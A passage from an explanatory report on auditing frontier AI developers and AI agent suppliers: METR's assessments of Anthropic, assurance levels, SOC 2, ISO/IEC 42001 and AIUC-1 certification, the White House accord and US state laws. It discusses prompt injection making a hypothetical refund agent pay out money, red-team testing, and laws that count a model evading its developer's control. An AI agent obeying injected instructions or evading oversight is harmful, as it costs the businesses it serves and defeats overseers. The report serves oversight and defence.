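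A comment like this helps because readers can't judge a passage they can't see, but it is available only if the company asks for it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence about AI's effect on its research, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. METR (2026) did assess the report's argument and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because Anthropic drew on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

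Follow-up means checking whether the company has acted on the recommendations. In 2025 METR advised Anthropic to document worrying incidents more thoroughly and to test its monitors against known cases of misbehaviour. An auditor returning a year later would ask for the incident records and test results, since a statement that the company had accepted the advice would prove little.

An audit opinion also needs to list the events that would end its validity. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of settings that can change overnight. The 2025 review included such a condition. Anthropic had specified which later models its argument would cover, and METR agreed with those limits and agreed that Opus 4.1 fell within them. A model outside them would need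 a new review.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can publish the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much each auditor verified and how much they took on trust. The table applies the four levels to a hypothetical developer's claim that no employee can copy the model weights unnoticed.

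| Level | Length of audit | What the auditor would see | What she would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | A written account of who can reach the weights, and interviews with key staff | That the account is complete and that staff follow it |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | At least several months | Security documents, past incidents, samples of logs, and interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company has disclosed every copy of the weights |
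| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Detailed logs that resist tampering, and any area that concerns her | That the company has not built an elaborate deception |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All the company's systems, hardware and governance, with checks designed to catch deception | Her own staff, tools and methods |

At AAL-1, the auditor might learn that the weights are in encrypted storage and that two people must approve every copy. She might notice that the rule does not mention the engineers who maintain the storage. She can question the model, but this does not reveal who can copy its weights.

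At AAL-2, the auditor can check whether people follow the rule. She takes a sample of last month's copies and checks that two people approved each one. In an interview, an engineer may mention a shortcut that the team uses for urgent jobs. But a thief's copy would not be in the list of approved copies, so a sample with no missing approvals shows only that honest employees follow the rule.

At AAL-3, the auditor can choose her own evidence and compare records that different teams keep. If the network equipment recorded 500 transfers large enough to contain the weights and the storage log shows only 480 of them, the log has missed 4%, and she can investigate the 20 missing transfers. A copy carried out of the building on a drive would appear in neither record, so she also needs to check physical security at the doors. She could test the alarm by having a trusted employee try to copy the weights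 without the security team knowing. If the alarm catches ten attempts out of ten, she can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 26% of such attempts, and a real thief would look for a method she had not tried.

At AAL-4, the auditor also has to consider that the company may be lying. It might have falsified the logs or be keeping a second copy of the weights in a data centre she has never heard of. To rule this out, she would need an account of all the company's hardware and continuous checks on how the company uses it. Brundage and colleagues compare this level of assurance to the verification that countries would want before relying on a treaty.

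Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and describes it as the peak of current practice. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It predicted that AAL-2 would become achievable by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and better protection for secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

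Higher levels cost more and expose more secrets, so Brundage and colleagues would reserve them for cases where a mistaken opinion would do serious harm or where companies have strong reasons to cut corners. By that reasoning, AAL-1 is too low for the claim about the weights, and an AAL-1 opinion would add little to the developer's own assurance.

### METR's assessments of Anthropic in November 2026

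METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic's models speed up its staff's work on new models. Faster progress matters for safety because it leaves less time to notice a dangerous ability before the next model arrives.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the exercise from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. According to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the internal data included training metrics, computing power, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither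 asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. The length of the work and the range of records would fit AAL-2, but the narrow scope and the lack of direct testing would not.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. In the public part of the evidence, an index that combines many test scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

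In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. According to Brinsa, METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who sets up ten experiments in the time one used to take may still have to wait for computing power, and all ten may fail.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as development proceeding "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, omitting the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Such omissions can create an expectations gap within hours of publication.

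Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes an analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

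Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could make the problem worse. But the redactions mattered far more than in 2025. Readers who don't want to rely on METR's judgement have only the public index, whose estimates range from almost no acceleration to nearly three times the old rate. If a second group of experts or a regulator could read the full version, they could check METR's judgement without the secrets being published. Mowshowitz goes further and wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

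On the same day, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, and in this case its access to the private version produced useful information for readers. In the public version, Anthropic had described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, METR found that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

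METR could compare Anthropic's public sentence with what the company had written privately, and tell readers that Anthropic was less sure than it sounded. An auditor who checked only whether the sentence was true might have passed it, because 1.97 is less than two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

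### Who pays the auditor

An auditor paid by the company she examines has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI would be in the same position because there are few frontier developers. An audit firm with four equally large clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left after a harsh opinion.

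Some safeguards leave the payment in place but limit its influence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. A new body would supervise the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for the auditors of American listed companies, and could withdraw their accreditation. Private organisations would carry out most of the audits, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and because the proposal avoids giving one institution all the power over AI oversight.

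A more thorough remedy is to change who pays, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on this. Donors could fund audits. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But donors can lose interest, and they may have strong views on AI. Insurers would have a direct reason to want accurate audits, at least for the losses they cover. Developers could also pay into a common fund that chooses the auditor, as researchers arranged for pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. A developer could not then dismiss an auditor it disliked, although developers would probably want a say in how the fund was run.

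An unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access. Anthropic has said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but Anthropic also decides which evaluators to admit. The terms can differ even between two projects by the same evaluator. METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release was unpaid, but METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. For the November assessment, Brinsa reports that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions.

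METR has published conclusions unfavourable to Anthropic, and Anthropic gave METR more access after the critical review in May. This is encouraging, but it is evidence about only one evaluator and one company. A developer that expects a bad result can choose not to invite an evaluator, and its customers will then have no critical report.

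## Certificates and attestations that companies buy

Few companies that sell AI products will ever give outsiders the access METR had at Anthropic. Most show their customers a certificate or an attestation report instead. A certificate states that a company meets a published standard. In an attestation report, an accountant gives an opinion on whether the company's controls match its description of them. A company can use one such document to answer the same questions from hundreds of customers.

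Suppose the online shop decides to replace its refund agent with a ready-made one, and the supplier's website displays badges for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. Some real suppliers hold all three. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit and advisory firms, added AIUC-1 to the other two in May.

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | The American accountants' body AICPA | ISO and IEC | AIUC, a start-up |
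| Who examines | A licensed independent accountant | An accredited certification body | AIUC tests the agent, and an auditor checks the other evidence |
| What they sample | Records of controls, on one date (type 1) or over some months (type 2) | Documents, then evidence that staff follow them | Policies, technical documents and the agent's responses to simulated attacks |
| How long it lasts | No fixed expiry, but buyers usually expect a new report each year | Three years, with yearly checks | One year, with new tests at least every three months |
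| What it leaves out | Most risks specific to agents | How any particular agent behaves | Agents, tools and versions that the supplier did not submit |

### SOC 2 reports

*AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists the five areas that a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) examination can cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, and the company decides whether to add the others.

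A type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the company had suitable controls on a single date. For a type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. A type 1 report might confirm that the refund agent's supplier has a procedure for closing the accounts of employees who leave. For a type 2 report, the accountant might pick 25 employees who left that year and check that the supplier closed each account on time.

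If the supplier mishandled 10% of departures, a random sample of 25 would miss the problem about 7% of the time, compared with about 60% if it mishandled 2%. A clean type 2 report is therefore good evidence against widespread neglect but weak evidence against occasional lapses, which matter because a thief needs only one forgotten account.

A SOC report covers only the services and dates it names. AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026) gives the scope as 188 AWS cloud services and the 12 months to 31 March 2026. A customer who reads those reports in December 2026 learns nothing from them about the previous eight months.

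The AICPA wrote the current criteria in 2017, before companies used agents built on language models. In October 2026 it proposed a revision that mentions prompt manipulation, data poisoning, model monitoring and the management of training data. It will take comments until 15 January 2027. The new criteria would apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, although accountants could adopt them earlier.

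The AI material in the draft consists of "points of focus". Under the existing rules, these guide the accountant's judgement, and a company doesn't have to satisfy each one. A SOC 2 report from 2028 could therefore still contain little about prompt injection. AICPA is also consulting on how companies should describe their systems in these reports (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Better descriptions would help a buyer see whether a report covers the agent.

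### A certified process and a vulnerable agent

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to govern its AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, describes a two-stage audit in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The auditor first reviews the management system's documents and design, then checks whether it works in practice. In the second stage, the auditor might choose several of the organisation's products and check that someone assessed the risks of each one and approved the risks that remained.

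A supplier can pass this audit and still sell a vulnerable agent. Suppose it tests its refund agent and finds that 20% of prompt injection attacks succeed. It records the result, and a senior manager accepts the risk. The auditor might question that decision, but the supplier has followed its process, and the standard sets no maximum success rate for attacks. Based on the earlier figures, the shop that bought the agent can expect to lose $160,000 a year, even though the supplier is certified.

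A second supplier might have no certificate and no written policy, but sell an agent that can't pay more than $50 without a person's approval. The shop's money would be safer with the second supplier, at least at first. But if an update removed the limit, there might be nobody at the supplier whose job is to notice. An ISO certificate is useful evidence that somebody has that job, and the shop couldn't find that out by attacking the agent.

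Auditors can find more specific criteria in the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a list of controls for AI systems. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explains how to check those controls at companies that develop models. The auditor confirms that the developer can filter or block hostile prompts, including prompts in several languages or in forms other than text, and that it does regular red teaming and uses the findings to improve its defences. These checks are much closer to what the shop wants to know, but the auditor must still judge how many successful attacks are too many.

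### AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, in 2025. The security executive Lenny Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and privacy (*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*). One control, as reproduced by LatticeFlow AI, calls for qualified third parties to test the system against hostile inputs and prompt injection.

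According to *What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026), the AIUC-1 process usually takes four to eight weeks. Sigman works for Schellman, which sells AIUC-1 audits. AIUC's staff first compare the company's practices with the standard and help the company fix any gaps. They then test the agent for problems such as prompt injection, leaked data and unsafe use of tools. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence. Fieldguide says that certification involves thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents.

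Fin, a supplier that holds the certificate, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that a company must have its agent tested at least every three months to keep the certificate valid. If the supplier replaces the underlying model on a random day, the next scheduled test will be about six weeks away on average and at most three months away. That is a long time for a customer to rely on an old result, but much better than waiting for a yearly audit.

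Nasr and colleagues' results showed that the number of attack scenarios matters less than whether the testers adapt them. The shop should therefore ask whether AIUC's testers tried new attacks after the first ones failed. Zeltser adds that a company can satisfy some of the safety and society controls with documents alone, so a buyer needs to see what testing was done.

In October 2026, AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Combining them is sensible because an attacker may enter through an employee's account as easily as through the agent. The sellers call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*), but if the supplier rents its model, neither the examination nor the certification audits the model's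 developer.

### Who checks the examiner

Accreditation is formal confirmation by a separate body that an examiner is competent and impartial. National accreditation bodies accredit the companies that issue ISO certificates. The certification company BSI advertises accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from ANAB in the United States, RvA in the Netherlands and UKAS in the United Kingdom.

In 2025, ISO and IEC published another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for organisations that certify AI management systems. It adds requirements specific to AI to the general rules for certification bodies, because an auditor may know how to examine a management system without understanding machine learning. A firm can sell ISO certificates without accreditation, so the shop should check who, if anyone, accredited the firm named on the supplier's certificate.

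SOC 2 relies on professional licences and on peer review, in which accountants examine the work of other accounting firms. The Journal of Accountancy reports that AICPA's Peer Review Board has given reviewers guidance on risks in SOC 2 work. AICPA also planned to expand its oversight of these reviews from June 2026, according to CertPro, a compliance company.

AIUC accredits the AIUC-1 auditors itself. Zeltser points out that it also writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that certification makes available. He compares this with the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that a lenient test would cost AIUC money on claims involving certified agents.

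The strength of that reply depends on who pays the claims. If AIUC sold policies on another insurer's behalf, that insurer would bear the direct losses. AIUC could still lose its partner if there were too many claims.

AIUC's role in fixing gaps creates a further conflict. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if it helped to design the controls it is reviewing. Desai runs Schellman and calls the joint offering promising, but this criticism appears to fit the process that Schellman's own employee describes, in which AIUC helps a company prepare and then tests the result. The separate auditor only partly reduces the problem, since AIUC tests how the agent behaves. AICPA's involvement brings in an established professional body but does not by itself separate AIUC's roles.

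In all three schemes, the company being examined normally chooses and pays its examiner. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another firm that sells audits, warns that careful auditors risk losing business to careless ones. Zeltser similarly argues that promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened SOC 2's credibility. Sullivan and Desai both wrote in November 2026 in response to the White House accord, and both their firms could gain from rules that exclude cheaper competitors.

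### How a narrow scope can mislead a buyer

Even a careful examination can mislead a customer who doesn't know what it covered. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as an agent and which one to submit. It might obtain a certificate for a version that only answers questions about refunds, then sell the shop a version that also issues them, and its website would show the same badge for both. Prompt injection could make the certified version give a wrong answer, but it could cost the shop $40,000 with the version it bought.

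An ISO certificate can also cover just one product or department, and a SOC 2 report may omit the servers that run the agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines tell auditors to confirm that earlier audits included the developer's training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. They also tell auditors to compare the developer's list of models with its training logs before choosing a sample, in case the list is incomplete.

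The shop should ask for the full report and compare it with the product it plans to buy. Zeltser recommends checking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and asking for the latest quarterly test results. The Cloud Security Alliance says it lists AIUC-1 certificates in a public registry. A registry can help a buyer confirm that a certificate is genuine, but not that it covers the right agent.

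### The accusations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of helping customers obtain worthless reports. deepdelver (2026) alleges in *Delve* that the company fabricated evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved them without proper checks. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the accusations concern SOC 2 and ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. They do not concern ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1.

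Delve disputes the accusations, which remain unproven. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the whistleblower claims the company produced identical audit reports, and that Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. Templates could plausibly explain identical descriptions of common controls, but not identical evidence from companies with different staff and systems. An investigator would therefore need to compare the underlying records as well as the wording.

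IANS warns that companies that relied on such reports may face the legal consequences if the reports prove false. If the shop had trusted a false report about the refund agent's supplier, it might still be held responsible for a leak of its customers' data.

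## What governments require, and where no audit is required

No government requires the refund agent's supplier to hold any of the three certificates it lists on its website. Governments do place other duties on companies that build or use AI, which news reports often group together as "oversight". Five of these duties need to be distinguished, because a company can fulfil one and have no obligations under the others.

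A company that must assess risk usually does so itself and may keep the result private. Outsiders can read a company's promises in its published framework, but nobody has to check that it keeps them. Authorities receive incident reports only after something has gone wrong. In a government test, officials examine a model, often for a few dangerous abilities, and learn little about how the company is run. An outside audit is the only one of these measures in which someone independent examines the company's own records and practices.

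The table shows which duties apply in December 2026 or have a fixed start date. Several laws use a threshold of computing power, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The American threshold is 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

| Law | Who it covers, and from when | Assess risk | Publish a framework | Report incidents | Government test | Outside audit |
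|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No general AI statute | No | No | No | Voluntary | Voluntary, promised by six companies |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million; from January 2027 | Yes | From 2028 | Within 72 hours | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Same thresholds; since January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Within 15 days | No | No |
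| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds; from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Within 72 hours | No | No |
| California privacy rules | Businesses that handle a lot of personal data; first audit reports due April 2028 | For some uses | No | Under a separate law | No | Yearly audit, but an employee may do it |
| EU rules on high-risk systems | Mainly companies that sell them; from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | No | Yes | Authorities may test | For some biometric systems and products |
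| EU rules on the most capable general models | Developers, normally above 10^25 operations; since August 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | The European Commission may test | No |
| UK data protection law | Anyone who handles personal data | For risky uses | No | Data breaches | Voluntary | No |
| China's generative AI rules | Services open to the public; since August 2023 | Yes | No | Under general cybersecurity law | Before launch | No |

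Illinois is the only place in the table that will require yearly outside audits of the largest developers. New York City has required independent audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but those audits check for bias, not security flaws.

### Federal law in the United States

No US federal statute requires a security audit of an AI system as such. In 2024, NTIA recommended compulsory audits for high-risk systems, but the recommendation never became law.

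Some older statutes apply to AI indirectly, because they protect a kind of data or organisation regardless of the software used. A hospital that connects a chatbot to patient records must cover that connection in the risk analysis required by federal health privacy rules. Federal agencies must have their information security independently evaluated every year, and an evaluator could choose to examine an agency's AI. Neither rule requires anyone to test a language model for prompt injection. The online shop sells ordinary goods and is neither a hospital nor a federal agency, so it has no federal duty to audit its refund agent.

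In June 2026 President Trump issued an order creating a voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before release (AGORA, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order provides for classified tests of what models can do, sets up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, and prioritises the use of AI in cyber defence.

The government did not publish the framework for these reviews. In September a coalition of advocates asked the President to release it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a test of hacking ability would help developers train for it and might teach attackers something. But officials could describe who conducts a review, how long it takes and what happens after a bad result without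 revealing the test questions. Until they do, a customer who hears that the government tested a model cannot tell whether the test was demanding or whether the developer changed anything because of it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies went further and promised outside audits. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with the President, as did Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign.

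The accord describes four layers of control. The White House announced the first dates on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them alongside the commitments in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What each company promised | First dates | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
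| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | Whom the team reports to day to day |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Get an independent assessment of whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, and when the work must finish |
| Board committee | Oversee the other three and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | What happens if it does not meet |

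This arrangement resembles the three lines that internal auditors recommend, with an outside check added. It differs most in the second layer, where the same internal team has to check the controls and ensure that problems are fixed, so it could end up checking its own fixes. A company could avoid this by splitting the team, but the accord does not require it to.

The outside assessment also covers less than the phrase "safety audit" suggests. According to the text reproduced in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the controls concern the capabilities and alignment of models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and whether models break into systems in unintended ways. Alignment means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The passage does not mention theft of model weights,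 so an auditor could complete the assessment described in the accord without checking who can copy the weights, unless the company adds that check to her contract.

The December announcement made the task even less clear. The September text calls for independent assessments of whether controls are "operating as intended", which is close to what an auditor does. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, has each company hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring can mean watching a dashboard that the company built. The difference will matter when someone has to decide whether a company has kept its commitments.

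The accord sets no qualifications for the firm a company hires, and no date for finishing an audit or publishing its result. A company could meet its deadline by signing a contract on 30 December with a firm that has never examined an AI developer, even if the firm then spent 2027 deciding what to examine. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could fill some of these gaps, but the companies under examination would then be writing the examiners' criteria.

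A company faces no penalty for breaking its promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. A company that advertised an audit it never had might still face a deception claim under ordinary consumer law, which would punish the false advertising without getting the audit done.

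The accord has some practical force. Six companies have publicly made the same promises, with deadlines close enough for journalists to check whether they are kept. A board committee that receives a bad report from an auditor will also find it harder to claim ignorance later. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start. The text leaves open the possibility of making the commitments law, though according to Duball the President still opposes federal legislation.

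### What Illinois will require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, contains most of what the accord lacks. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later, which gives developers time to build compliance programmes, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

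The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that first exceeds that revenue in 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029, and its audit duty would begin 90 days later, on 1 April.

From January 2027, such a company must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, pay a fee and renew the statement each year. Any developer of a model above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. If people are in imminent danger, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Whistleblower protections also start in 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier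 AI Safety Law* (2026).

From 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights, the use of third parties to assess risks, and the danger from models the developer uses internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

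All of this concerns catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several specified things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The shop's losses are far too small to count. At $40,000 per shop, a single incident would have to affect 25,000 shops to reach $1 billion. Even if the AI firm behind the shop's agent received a favourable Illinois audit, the shop would not learn from it whether a hostile email can trigger a refund.

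### How the Illinois audit would work

The developer hires a third party each year to audit its compliance with the section of the Act that covers the framework, the public reports on new models and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Auditors of frontier AI have not yet agreed on such standards, so the first few audits will probably do a lot to define them.

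Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent an auditor from owning shares in the developer or receiving a bonus for a clean report. An auditor who wants the same contract next year is still under pressure to report favourably. The Act's definitions do not cover "financial interest", so a court may have to decide whether an audit firm has one if it also earns large consulting fees from the developer.

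The auditor is entitled to all the material she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can make her read it on the premises and forbid her to copy it or take notes. These restrictions are sensible for details of how the developer protects its weights. If the developer applied them to everything, she would find it hard to compare what two departments told her, or to defend her opinion a year later.

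The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also disclose the auditor's methods, the kind of information reviewed, the names of the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Readers can work out from these disclosures how much the auditor verified, but the Act sets no minimum depth. An undemanding auditor might decide that a few interviews and a folder of documents are enough, though an audit could also involve months of work on the company's logs.

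Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may make the redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

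The redactions could be the weakest part of the Illinois Act. As with METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic, a regulator could check the auditor's judgement only by reading the full report. The Act appears not to guarantee this, because officials may ask for the report but the developer can give them a redacted copy. A separate clause protects unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so the legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

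The Act also largely leaves the content of the framework to the developer. Suppose one company promises to test its defences against theft every month, and another promises to "review security periodically". If the first misses two tests, its auditor may have to report a deviation, while the second could do much less and pass. The Act requires both companies to address theft and lets readers compare their promises, but it sets no required level of protection for the weights. The auditor must check compliance, but does not have to attack the company's systems or test their security in any other way.

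The auditor will check whether the developer has a process for identifying and responding to incidents. The requirement to report incidents to the state is in a different section from the one being audited, so on a literal reading the auditor need not check whether the developer reported each incident within 72 hours. A careful auditor who found an unreported incident would surely mention it.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, with revenue just above $500 million, these come to 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. The fines would matter little to larger developers, for whom a public lawsuit over safety is probably the stronger deterrent.

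### Which models the computing threshold covers

The threshold of 10^26 operations may now miss some of the most capable models, though it seemed a reasonable way to identify them when legislators chose it. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

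The Illinois law may still apply to Anthropic, because the Act counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, each figure is below the threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 puts the finished model above it. For a model near the threshold, coverage could therefore depend on whether Kaplan's figures include every stage the Act counts.

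"Most" also allows for exceptions. A company with even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, and if its revenue is high enough, it must hire an auditor. But the framework the auditor reviews covers only the models above the threshold. A yearly audit could therefore cover a developer's largest model but leave out a smaller one that more people use and that may be just as capable. If better methods let the developer train every new model below the 10^26 threshold, the duty to hire an auditor might eventually lapse.

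The developer also calculates how much computing power it has used. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high, so officials could not safely rely on outside estimates to catch a company that wrongly claimed to be below the threshold. An auditor with access to hardware records could check the developer's figure, but the Act requires audits only of companies already above the threshold.

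From 2029, the state's emergency management agency must publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the Act. A test of what models can do would reflect the danger more closely than a count of operations, but it would be harder to apply, since somebody has to run the test and developers could dispute the result. The count is still useful as a first filter, so legislators could keep it and add a power to designate capable models below the threshold, as the European Union has done.

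### California and New York

California's SB 53, the template for the other two state laws, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and uses the same thresholds as Illinois's law. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

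California's law requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model, but it does not require an audit. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. The disclosure still has some value, since customers and journalists can see which developers avoid outside evaluation. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, Ziosi treats much of the law's effect as depending on choices California has yet to make about how to implement it.

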